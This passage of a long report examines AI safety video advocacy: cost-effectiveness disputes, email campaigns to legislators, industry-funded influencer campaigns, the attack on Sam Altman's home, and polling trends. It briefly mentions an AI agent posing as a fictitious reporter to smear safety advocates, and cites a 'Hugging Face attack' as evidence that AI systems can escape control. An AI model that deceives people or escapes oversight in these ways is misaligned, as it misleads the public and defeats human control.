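| Abramovitch's first figures | 18 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Corrected minutes and Abramovitch's weight | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
| Corrected minutes and Trazzi's weight | 160 | 1.0 | 160 |

The same clips can therefore look like a waste of money or about as cost-effective as the better YouTube channels. Trazzi had an interest in a high score, but he published his reasons for each weight and halved his estimate of the clips' fidelity after another reader said it was too high.

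Miles's weight was also disputed. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people, mostly at a shared workspace and a social event in San Francisco, which AI safety creators they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Trazzi pointed out that Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and one of the few to show his face, so people would think of him first. He also noted that one of his own most popular videos is an interview with Miles, though Abramovitch had rated Trazzi's channel 60 times lower than Miles's.

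Abramovitch answered that many of Miles's viewers came from Computerphile, a computer science channel, and are the kind of technical young people AI safety most needs. He added that trading firms pay large sums to advertise on small channels with similar audiences. This is a reasonable case for a high weight if the aim is to recruit researchers. If the aim is to win votes for a new law, the weight of 12 makes no sense, because each viewer has one vote regardless of technical background. Abramovitch invited people to enter their own weights in his spreadsheet, but the headline result of 150 to 300 minutes uses his.

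Other corrections were factual. Abramovitch had listed the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, but Trazzi found that the podcast had about a million and that most of the rest came from short films on the same channel. Abramovitch said he had meant to cover the whole channel and that this estimate was especially rough. When a creator sent no data, he had assumed that viewers watched a third of each video, but Trazzi's most popular podcasts averaged 12 per cent. Miles wrote that he had received about $300,000 in total, not $1 million, and that the estimate left out his popular videos for Computerphile. By his calculation, the post had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen explained that the $1 million included a value for Miles's unpaid time. If counting that time is fair, the error shrinks to a factor of about four, which is still large because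 the other channels are judged against his.

Trazzi was annoyed that Abramovitch and Chen had published before checking all this with him. Chen replied that they had very little time for the project and preferred to publish early and correct mistakes in public. The corrections improved the data, but the estimates have other weaknesses that better data from the same creators can't fix. The list includes channels that people have heard of and leaves out those that failed, so a donor who backs an unknown creator should expect a lower return than the list's average. The host of Doom Debates, a debate channel that ranked near the bottom, complained that most of the channel's value lies in its chance of growing. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would predict a lot of it.

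Funders have used figures like these anyway. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* justified a three-month programme for 20 people partly on the grounds that each dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes. That figure describes existing channels and is weak evidence of what 20 newcomers will produce.

### Short clips and the value of another minute

Under the formula, one person watching for an hour is worth as much as 60 people watching for a minute each. Michael Dickens, who commented on the post, thought this was badly wrong because the first minute someone hears about AI risk probably matters far more than the hundredth. He ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, and Trazzi's clips came first with 217. AI in Context had 36, Species had 35 and Miles had 7. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers and had spent about $4.4 million, had 5.

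Another reader asked whether it would be better for 100 million people to watch two minutes or for four million to watch an hour. The hour scores higher under the formula, with 240 million minutes to 200 million. Abramovitch said he wasn't sure, but would choose the hour if five or six million people watched it. That makes an hour worth about 18 times as much as two minutes, although it is 30 times as long, so he values later minutes slightly less.

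Dickens suggested a much steeper decline, in which value follows the logarithm of the time watched, so each doubling adds the same amount. Counting from one minute, two minutes is one doubling and an hour is nearly six, so an hour is worth about six times as much as two minutes. By that measure, 100 million short views are worth far more in total than four million long ones. Nobody has measured which curve is right, and the experiments on persuasion don't settle it. Platforms report total minutes, not how many each person watched, so even someone who knew the curve could not apply it to their figures.

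Abramovitch defended long videos by asking when anyone had ever taken action because of a video of less than a minute. Spartz agreed, and said he had decided against making short clips because their creators can rarely get viewers to buy a product, let alone join a protest. He pointed to what advertisers pay. Long videos earn roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views from YouTube's advertisements and five to ten times that from sponsors, while a view of a short clip is worth 10 to 100 times less.

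These prices are some evidence of influence, because sponsors can count sales. But they reflect who can sell things, and a person may remember a new idea from a clip without buying anything. One reader argued that people who watch a clip will also see more videos about AI in their feeds. Some viewers may never have heard of the subject before, unlike the audience of a two-hour podcast.

Trazzi's data suggest that some people watch clips attentively. His most viewed one had 1.4 million views, and TikTok reported that 15.5 per cent of viewers watched all of it. About 11,000 people then followed him, equal to 0.8 per cent of views. AI in Context's first video, a long one, gained subscribers equal to 2.2 per cent of its views. That is nearly three times the clip's rate, but a much smaller difference than advertisers' prices would suggest. However, the clip was his best, and most of his viewing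 time comes from clips of one to four minutes, so the figures are weak evidence about 15-second videos. TikTok also relies less than YouTube on whom people follow, so a follower there is less useful than a YouTube subscriber.

Watch time and new followers are both proxies for what advocates want. Abramovitch told a reader that funders really want to buy engagement, career changes, protests and letters to governments. Trazzi concluded that people should count those outcomes directly.

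### Asking for one thing

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi proposes to replace minutes with actions:

Quality-adjusted views = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful actions per view

Views appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, and the formula counts actions weighted by audience and message. By this standard, Trazzi thought the best creator was one Abramovitch and Chen had left out.

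On 30 May 2025, Siliconversations, a fairly unknown YouTube channel, released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*. The trick was to use ControlAI's online tool to email a representative. The video had led to more than 2,000 emails when it had at most 80,000 views, a conversion rate of at least 2.5 per cent.

ControlAI had also worked with Rational Animations on a video that drew 1.4 million views. Trazzi heard from people at both organisations that it produced far fewer emails. He gives no number, but even 2,000 emails would have been only 0.14 per cent of views. He thinks this is because Siliconversations talked about sending emails throughout, while other creators explain AI risk and leave a link in the description.

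A rate of 2.5 per cent is very high for something that takes effort. Neblo's testimony to Congress, *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025), reports that only one in seven eligible US voters had contacted their representative about anything in the previous year. But this rate of 2.5 per cent is based on emails, and one person can send several. An American has two senators and a representative, and ControlAI's users have sent about five messages each over a longer period. If each person who responded to the video sent three emails, about 670 people responded, or 0.8 per cent of views.

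The case also proves little about why people acted. Siliconversations' viewers may have been regulars who already trusted the presenter, while YouTube showed the Rational Animations video to many more strangers. The people who are easiest to persuade usually watch first, so the share who acted might have fallen sharply if the smaller video had reached a million people. Some viewers might have sent an email soon anyway. A fair test would randomly show similar viewers one of two versions of the same video, one ending with a single repeated request and the other with a list of links.

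AI in Context's first video ended with a section on what to do, with links to several organisations, but most viewers had left by then. *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, AI in Context's post announcing its second video, asked readers to subscribe, share it or leave a comment. The third video adapts the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026, *New Video*). Its companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, offers ways to build skills and find a job in the field, along with critiques of the book. These suit viewers who might change careers, but someone with ten minutes to spare and no wish for a new job would probably find it easier to send an email.

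Asking for too much can also limit a creator's audience, since a video devoted entirely to one request may appeal mainly to people who already agree. Trazzi admits that his formula is short-sighted, because a video that introduces millions of people to the subject might score almost nothing on actions, even though some of those people may act after the fifth or sixth thing they watch. He suggests comparing clips with clips and podcasts with podcasts, and asking where most people drop out between first hearing of AI risk and acting on it.

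Data on these later stages are scarce. Trazzi says an interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects AI to end in catastrophe, led many people to sign up with PauseAI, but he doesn't say how many. ControlAI is in a better position to know because it runs the tools people use to contact lawmakers. According to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), it worked on 14 videos with creators who have over 20 million subscribers between them, and more than 30,000 people contacted lawmakers through its tools. The report doesn't give a figure for each video. The average would be about 2,100 people per video if all of them had come from the 14 videos, but some must have come by other routes. Publishing each video's views and the number of people who contacted lawmakers through it would answer several questions that Siliconversations' single case leaves open.

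### Whether the messages move legislators

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026) estimates how often emails persuade British politicians to sign ControlAI's statement. By May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, and British people on the group's mailing list had sent over 10,000 emails. Those emails on their own won an estimated 5 to 10 of the signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. They acknowledge the conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on their draft, so their figures probably don't understate its success.

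Meetings worked far better. ControlAI held more than 160 with about three staff, and roughly half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a briefing. Emails take far less effort, and they may have made some politicians more willing to accept a meeting, which the estimate would miss. But ControlAI got most of its support by writing to politicians directly and meeting them, although IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* presents that support as an example of online momentum turning into political pressure.

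The messages and the signatures also come largely from different countries. If the British emails numbered only a little over 10,000, more than nine in ten of the 160,000 messages ControlAI had counted by January 2026 went to the United States. By May, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 offices there, but the volunteers give no count of supporters.

Older British campaigns had mixed results with the same method:

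| Campaign | What the public did | What politicians did |
|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth, from 2005 | About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs | 412 MPs signed a motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | 75,523 people registered as supporters and pressed their representatives | 246 politicians backed its climate and nature bill over five and a half years |
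| Project Climate Vote, Greenpeace, from 2023 | 223,737 people pledged to vote with the climate in mind, and supporters sent candidates 10,315 emails | Direct engagement with politicians was modest |

The Big Ask shows that mass letter-writing can contribute to a major law. But it had a coalition of over 100 organisations and addressed a problem most people already accepted. Signing that kind of motion also commits an MP to very little. Greenpeace's campaign shows how few people may go on to write, even after volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors. lgonza's comparison covers well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so it can't show how often letter-writing achieves nothing.

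Evidence from the United States comes mainly from companies that sell or promote advocacy tools. Modern Action's *Answer what matters* reports that 92 per cent of congressional staff say individual messages influence undecided lawmakers, against 56 per cent for form letters, though these are staff impressions. The page also describes a Yale field experiment in which legislators who saw figures for opinion in their districts moved their votes towards it, while the votes of those who didn't see them were unrelated to it. The experiment is stronger evidence that legislators respond to constituents' opinions, but emails from people who watched one YouTube video are a poor guide to opinion in a district, so a campaign might do more with a good local poll.

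Making emails easier to send may also make each one less influential. FiscalNote's *Beyond the Send*, about the company's own email software, reports that users sent 15 per cent more emails than the year before, but that more messages did not bring more attention. The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* lets people choose the issues they care about, drafts a message they can edit, and then sends it. These messages are more personal than a form letter, but office staff who receive hundreds of polished messages on the same few issues may well treat them as a single message.

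A large number of public comments can overwhelm an institution that isn't used to receiving them. Futurism describes a campaign against air-quality rules in California, in which an email tool called CiviClick helped to send tens of thousands of comments to a regional board. A consultant who ran the campaign claimed in a sponsored interview that the tool made "the ultimate difference", and sources inside the agency agreed that the volume of messages had affected the decision. At least three people later said they didn't know CiviClick had sent comments in their names. AI safety groups could send as many comments to a state agency or a town council, but they would need to be able to prove that every sender was real and had agreed to the message.

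The House of Lords has held two debates following ControlAI's campaign. In March 2026, 11 MPs also proposed an amendment that would let ministers order AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered it when the volunteers wrote, and signing a statement is a much weaker commitment than voting for a binding law.

### Careers

Someone who changes jobs because of a video may do more for AI safety than thousands who send an email. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Robert Miles's videos. If Miles's work cost $1 million and persuaded only these three, the cost per career was about $330,000. Counting only the grants of about $300,000, it was about $100,000. The real cost is probably much lower, because Abramovitch found these three by chance among about 50 people and Miles has had a large audience for years.

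But Abramovitch met these people in places where AI safety workers gather, and viewers who went on to do something else weren't there. Three in 50 therefore doesn't show how many of Miles's viewers changed careers. Some of the three might also have found the field without Miles, since people who enjoy technical videos about AI have other ways to hear of it.

80,000 Hours could collect better evidence than this. It says it recently surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and found around 181 new placements it could attribute to the board. It could ask the people in those jobs where they first heard about AI risk and whether a particular video had made a difference. Trazzi also suggested that it check whether visitors increased after Miles linked to its careers advice. Abramovitch thinks such a career change often takes one to three years, so anyone persuaded by AI in Context's first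 video in the summer of 2025 may only now be applying for jobs.

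## Organised opposition, distrust and backlash

Both safety groups and groups funded by AI industry investors and executives pay creators to talk about AI. Some posts that directly attack AI safety advocates appear to be paid for.

### Build American AI

Build American AI is a nonprofit that promotes the American AI industry. At least some of its money comes from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, Leading the Future had raised at least $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. It had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. Build American AI does not have to name its other donors.

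Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, learned of Build American AI's creator campaign when she was offered money to join. She described it in WIRED in May 2026, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry's lobbying. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that in the first phase, lifestyle creators praised American AI in posts about family routines or personal productivity. One of them, Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, marked her post as an advertisement but did not name the advertiser. The Insider's Russian article *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* adds that the post now names Build American AI as her partner.

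The second phase was about China. Marketing agencies offered creators $5,000 for a TikTok video. In one suggested script, the speaker has just learned that China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI, and worries that it could get her children's data and take American jobs. The organisers encouraged creators to deliver such messages while cooking or looking after children. Some creators refused because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

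The scripts don't have to mention AI safety. A viewer who comes to believe that America must beat China has a reason to oppose a pause, even without having heard the case for one. The campaign also used creators who rarely talk about politics, the kind who did well in the experiment by Chmel and colleagues. But that experiment measured the effect of months of viewing, and a single $5,000 video may do very little.

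OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with either group and had given them no funding or other support. In June it added that the Brockmans' support was personal and that it does not direct Leading the Future. Palantir, a software company whose executives Leading the Future lists among its supporters, also denied funding the groups. Obsolete doubts that OpenAI is so separate. OpenAI's president, Brockman, gave $25 million, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, helped set up the super PAC, though he says he is not involved in its daily work. Build American AI's director also called OpenAI a funder in a text to a reporter, which OpenAI denied. Brockman's funding is well documented, but the claim that OpenAI itself pays for this work is not.

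Build American AI also claims more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that it had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking people to help "beat China" and keep jobs at home by giving their contact details. People had viewed the advertisements 10 to 12 million times by early March. If nearly all the supporters came from the advertisements, each supporter cost about a dollar, and one view in every 20 to 24 produced a supporter. This is higher than the rate at which views of the Siliconversations video led to emails, but giving contact details takes less effort than writing to a politician.

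Many of these people may sincerely agree with the advertisements. But someone can want America to beat China without opposing safety tests, and a politician who hears only the total can't tell which view people hold. Transformer compares the list to one built by the cryptocurrency industry, which helped the industry present its demands as those of ordinary voters. Build American AI and Leading the Future did not address Transformer's questions about the campaign.

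A contractor for Build American AI used a news site with reporters who did not exist. In February 2026, a "Michael Chen" from the site asked PauseAI to comment for an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, which relies on the investigative publication Model Republic, describes Chen as an AI agent and says the site's ownership appears to lead back to OpenAI, though that link is an inference. Leading the Future said that an outside vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had ended the arrangement. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) says that Leading the Future and OpenAI may be telling the truth when they distance themselves from the site, but that layers of agencies also give funders a convenient way to deny responsibility.

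### Posts that look paid for

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that over 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. The evidence comes from their links, which usually led from a shortened address to the article, passing briefly through mycreator.studio. The mycreator.studio address contained a code for the creator and the campaign, so whoever ran the site could count the clicks each creator produced.

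Model Republic concludes that Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, ran the site. Some claims in the investigation are much better supported than others:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The influencers' links passed through the same tracking site | The links themselves | Documented |
| Urban Legend ran the site | Web addresses that name the company as the source of the click, and older links from a creator who confirmed working for it | Strong inference |
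| The influencers earned money from the posts | The company's terms from 2023, which promise fees for clicks or other actions, and one influencer's public invitation to sign up | Likely overall, but unproven for most posts |
| Groups tied to the AI industry paid for the campaigns | One post labelled as an advertisement that named Build American AI, and other campaigns for articles that suited such groups | Documented for one post, and otherwise uncertain |

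Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke", and that the Trump administration is right about China and chips, including Nvidia's chip sales. Only three of the promoted articles favoured caution or safety. Since some of the articles attack OpenAI, one set of industry donors is unlikely to have paid for everything. Urban Legend also appears to work for clients who disagree with each other.

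In an earlier case, in January 2026, about a dozen conservative influencers used similarly worded posts to attack the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to let Congress review exports of advanced AI chips to rival countries. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* lists phrases the posts had in common, such as "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two of the influencers made the same rare typing error, a lower-case L in place of the I in "AI". Several said or implied that Democrats were behind the bill, though its sponsor and all its co-sponsors were Republicans.

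The identical error strongly suggests that at least two influencers copied from the same text. As Model Republic acknowledges, it doesn't show that anyone paid them, because political allies often share talking points for free. The reporter got no reply from Nvidia, from the marketing firm that had previously paid some of these influencers, or from the nine influencers who could be reached. Model Republic's follow-up on a Florida bill, *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, found some of the same accounts involved and reported that one influencer was a recruiter for the marketing firm, but it still had no proof of payment.

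Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, the campaign group working with one of the Frame fellows. It has an interest in embarrassing the industry, so its guesses about who paid deserve more caution than the links, which it has published for others to check. Neither investigation measured whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

### The word "doomer"

Some of the articles the influencers promoted attack "AI doomers". The word suggests someone who is sure that AI will end in catastrophe, but opponents use it for many other people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Donald Trump apply it to the AI safety community in general. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Nvidia has used the term for those it blames for proposals to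 limit its sales to China, although the proposals came from Republicans.

The label "doomer" makes a disagreement about evidence sound like a difference in temperament. It lets critics dismiss advocates as gloomy without explaining how a company would stop a system that resisted being shut down. The label also groups people who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence with those who want safety tests before release, so moderates have to answer for the most extreme statements and, since April 2026, for an alleged attempted murder. The headline of *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) introduced the suspect as "a 20-year-old AI doomer".

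Advocates have made the "doomer" label easier to apply by asking each other for their "P(doom)" and naming one of their YouTube channels Doom Debates. An outsider who hears these in-jokes could reasonably think the movement chose the name itself.

"Effective altruist" is now used in a similar way. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many early donors to AI safety belong to it. In September 2026, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was posting memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy, including one from the Department of War. Most viewers have probably never met an effective altruist, so the memes may be their introduction to the term.

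### The criticisms and the replies

Critics raise serious objections to AI safety advocacy, the most basic being that its predictions lack scientific support. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, experts who reject claims of imminent danger think the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is. A critic could add that no experiment on today's systems can show what a superintelligence would do, and that a prediction without a date can never be proved wrong.

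Advocates can answer that the lack of such an experiment is equally a problem for anyone who says superintelligence would be safe. If only a disaster could provide conclusive evidence, governments have to act before they have it. Advocates can also cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence that existing systems can already escape control. These replies are good reasons for precautions, but much weaker support for MIRI's claim that rushing ahead will very likely kill everyone, because a dangerous, uncontrolled system could do many kinds of harm far less severe than extinction.

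Another objection is that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, made a strong version of this argument to The Philadelphia Inquirer. She said that money pouring into the opposing camps has polarised the field, and that policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or resist. In her view, this undermines their response just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

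The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi tested readers, not policymakers, so they don't answer Hickok's complaint. A better reply is that safety groups have helped to build coalitions for broader rules. The Future of Life Institute points to a declaration on AI policy, signed by labour unions and a conservative think tank, that lists "Accountability for AI companies" among its priorities. Rules of that kind could help someone whom an AI system had unfairly refused a job. But Hickok's complaint will still hold if the coalition uses its influence to focus on superintelligence and leaves discrimination for later.

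Critics also say that the warnings serve large AI companies. They argue that a company is advertising its product when it calls it powerful enough to end civilisation, and that the rules that follow may shut out smaller rivals. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for audits, for example, a company that earns $50 billion would spend 0.01 per cent of its revenue on them, while one that earns $10 million would spend half. The super PACs make the narrower claim that regulation would favour Anthropic. Its founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, and its early investors included two of the AI safety movement's largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn.

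The policies advocates ask for are the strongest evidence against this charge. A ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic along with everyone else, and a law can exempt small developers from expensive audits. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks many advocates are too close to the AI companies, but even he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they are not raising the alarm to help those companies. Anthropic says that good governance requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself. The charge is more plausible against groups that want moderate rules and take Anthropic's money. Transformer noted that Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor was Anthropic.

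The remaining objection is that a few rich people paid for the whole debate. Experts who agree with each other may sound independent even though the same donors paid for their training, and voters can't remove those donors. Sacks goes further, claiming that Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation, bought a global publicity campaign. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had an effect, he cites a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms (Fortune, 2025).

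The poll doesn't support that conclusion. China and the United States differ in their politics, media, censorship and recent economic growth, any of which could affect what people think of AI. Most of the donors' money went to elite institutions. The Seismic Foundation's research suggests that the public still worries less about existential risk than about jobs or relationships, so if the donors were trying to frighten Americans about extinction, they had little success.

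The concern about shared funding is reasonable even if the donors are sincere, because a researcher whose salary depends on people taking existential risk seriously will find it harder to conclude that the risk is small. Advocates can reduce this conflict of interest by publishing who funds them and by relying more on experts with no financial ties to the movement. They can also fairly say that a donor's wealth doesn't make an argument false, and that their opponents have very rich donors too.

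### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, according to the authorities, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. Less than an hour later, the man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene (SFist, *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House*, 2026).

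The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, faces state charges that include the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and federal charges involving explosives and an unregistered gun. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May (WTOP News, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). In June, police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). On 8 July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The claims about his motive come from prosecutors and defence lawyers and have not been tested at trial.

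Prosecutors rely on a document they say he wrote. It warned of humanity's "impending extinction", threatened Altman and executives at other AI companies, and urged others to commit crimes. He allegedly wrote that he had to "lead by example". The document ended with a letter to Altman that began "If by some miracle you live", according to Local News Matters.

Diamond Ward, the lawyer for the man accused of a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman, blames an acute mental health crisis and denies that her client wanted to hurt anyone. She called the case "a property crime, at best" and said he had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the danger of AI (KTVU, *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*). His parents said he had recently become mentally ill and they had been trying to get him treatment.

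These accounts differ on what he intended, but all describe him as afraid of AI. A person can be seriously ill and also believe that AI will kill everyone, and the illness may explain why he allegedly turned to violence when almost everyone else with that belief does not.

The man charged in the attack on Sam Altman's home had come across AI safety advocacy. A Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. PauseAI said he had no role in the group but had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier. None of the roughly 34 messages he posted there explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as "ambiguous", according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026).

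Lehane and others in the industry blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". The argument deserves a proper answer, even though OpenAI benefits from it. If campaigners say that a few named executives are about to kill everyone's children and that governments are doing nothing, a listener may decide that violence is self-defence. Large campaigns now reach many millions of people, so violence could follow even if only one of them reaches that conclusion.

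But nobody has shown that any particular video, book or post led to the attack. Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker might have played a part, and added that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Public figures also need to be able to describe a danger they believe in. It is more useful to distinguish between warning of a danger and encouraging people to attack those responsible. The Center for AI Safety had already made a similar distinction when it parted ways with John Sherman after his remark about burning down laboratories.

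Safety groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation have no place in the debate about AI. PauseAI disclosed the suspect's messages, and Discord banned him. Giving frightened viewers something lawful and worthwhile to do may matter more than condemning violence after an attack, since people who see no other way to reduce a danger may be more willing to consider violence. This is a guess, and the research on frightening messages doesn't examine it.

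Some of the most violent posts attributed to doomers may not have come from advocates. Obsolete reports that Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project connected Build American AI to two X accounts on opposite sides of the debate, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". Two weeks before the attack, John Doomer posted a picture of an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911". If they are right about the connection, a group that benefits when AI safety advocates seem violent had ties to an account that made them look violent. Obsolete does not give the evidence for the connection or say who wrote the posts, so the posts cannot safely be blamed on Build American AI's leaders.

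### Whether AI risk is becoming partisan

Opposition to the AI industry still crosses party lines. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the shared declaration had support from Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right and Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders on the left. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described similar opposition in late 2025. In Engagious' focus groups, the August script worked with both liberals and conservatives.

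The administration's memes give Trump's supporters a reason to see AI safety as the other side's cause, and the posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act did the same by blaming Democrats for a Republican bill. People who know little about a subject often follow politicians they trust, so these messages could matter more for chip exports or alignment than for abortion or taxes.

Humans First shows how hard it can be to keep left and right together. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reports that the group began as a bipartisan coalition but split into left and right wings because its organisers decided the two sides spoke different political languages. Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, became prominent on the right. When Trump signed a weaker order on AI oversight than her side had wanted, she still called it a victory.

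The group drew suspicion despite her politics. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether she was, knowingly or not, the conservative face of a movement that effective altruists had started. Sacks attacked the group on similar grounds and shared an article by Jordan Schachtel. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks, and his articles also appear in the campaigns that Model Republic traced to Urban Legend. A Humans First member who is both a conservative and an effective altruist replied that Sacks had misrepresented a sincere campaign.

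Supporters of regulation are also spending money to win over conservatives. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The group may fear losing conservatives, or it may think they are unusually open to persuasion.

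This evidence is all about politicians, organisers and donors, who can divide along party lines long before voters do. The quarrel among Trump's supporters also suggests that the parties have not settled their positions.

### Whether viewers care who paid

Both sides could lose trust if viewers learn who pays for their videos, but no experiment seems to have compared responses to the same AI video with and without its funder's name. The closest evidence comes from *Just the Facts*, in which telling people that an AI system would try to persuade them did not detectably make it less persuasive. However, that warning revealed only an intention to persuade, while a funder's name also reveals a possible motive, which viewers may care about more.

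An attack from the AI industry may have helped Alex Bores, a New York state politician who wrote a bill on AI safety standards. Leading the Future chose him as its first target while he was running in a Democratic congressional primary and was far from the front-runner. Semafor judged that the attack gave his campaign "a nice boost" because he could tell voters that the industry was frightened of him. This is a journalist's impression of one race, and Democratic primary voters may dislike technology billionaires more than most people do.

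The information in a label probably matters too. Strahle's original post disclosed that she had been paid, but not that the money came from a group tied to an AI industry super PAC. Her followers might have assumed she was advertising an app. Viewers might make the same mistake if a safety group labels a video "sponsored" without explaining that the sponsor wants superintelligence banned.

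## Whether public opinion has moved, and why

People on both sides of the AI debate are paying to change public opinion. Pollsters have to ask the same question repeatedly to find out whether opinion has moved. Our World in Data, a research website, notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare and that most surveys cover only a single point in time.

The existing survey series measure different things and show different trends. General concern about AI jumped in 2023 and then levelled off. Fear of extinction fell after 2023 and has since risen among liberals. At the end of 2025, most Americans already wanted more regulation but very few treated AI as a priority, though the share who did has since tripled.

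### General concern

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the share who are more concerned:

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
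| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and before advocates had made most of their videos. The national figure then barely changed for three years, because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Voters had therefore begun to divide by party before the administration's memes about effective altruists appeared in September 2026.

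Younger adults are another exception. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years, while concern among younger adults kept rising. It reached 55 per cent in June 2026, the first time it had exceeded half.

A Quinnipiac University poll found more movement. The share of Americans who think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). Pew's question may miss this kind of change, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

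In early 2026, voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their net opinion of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to an NBC News poll reported by Transformer. A single poll, however dramatic, can show how unpopular AI was at the time but not whether it had become less popular.

### Fear of extinction

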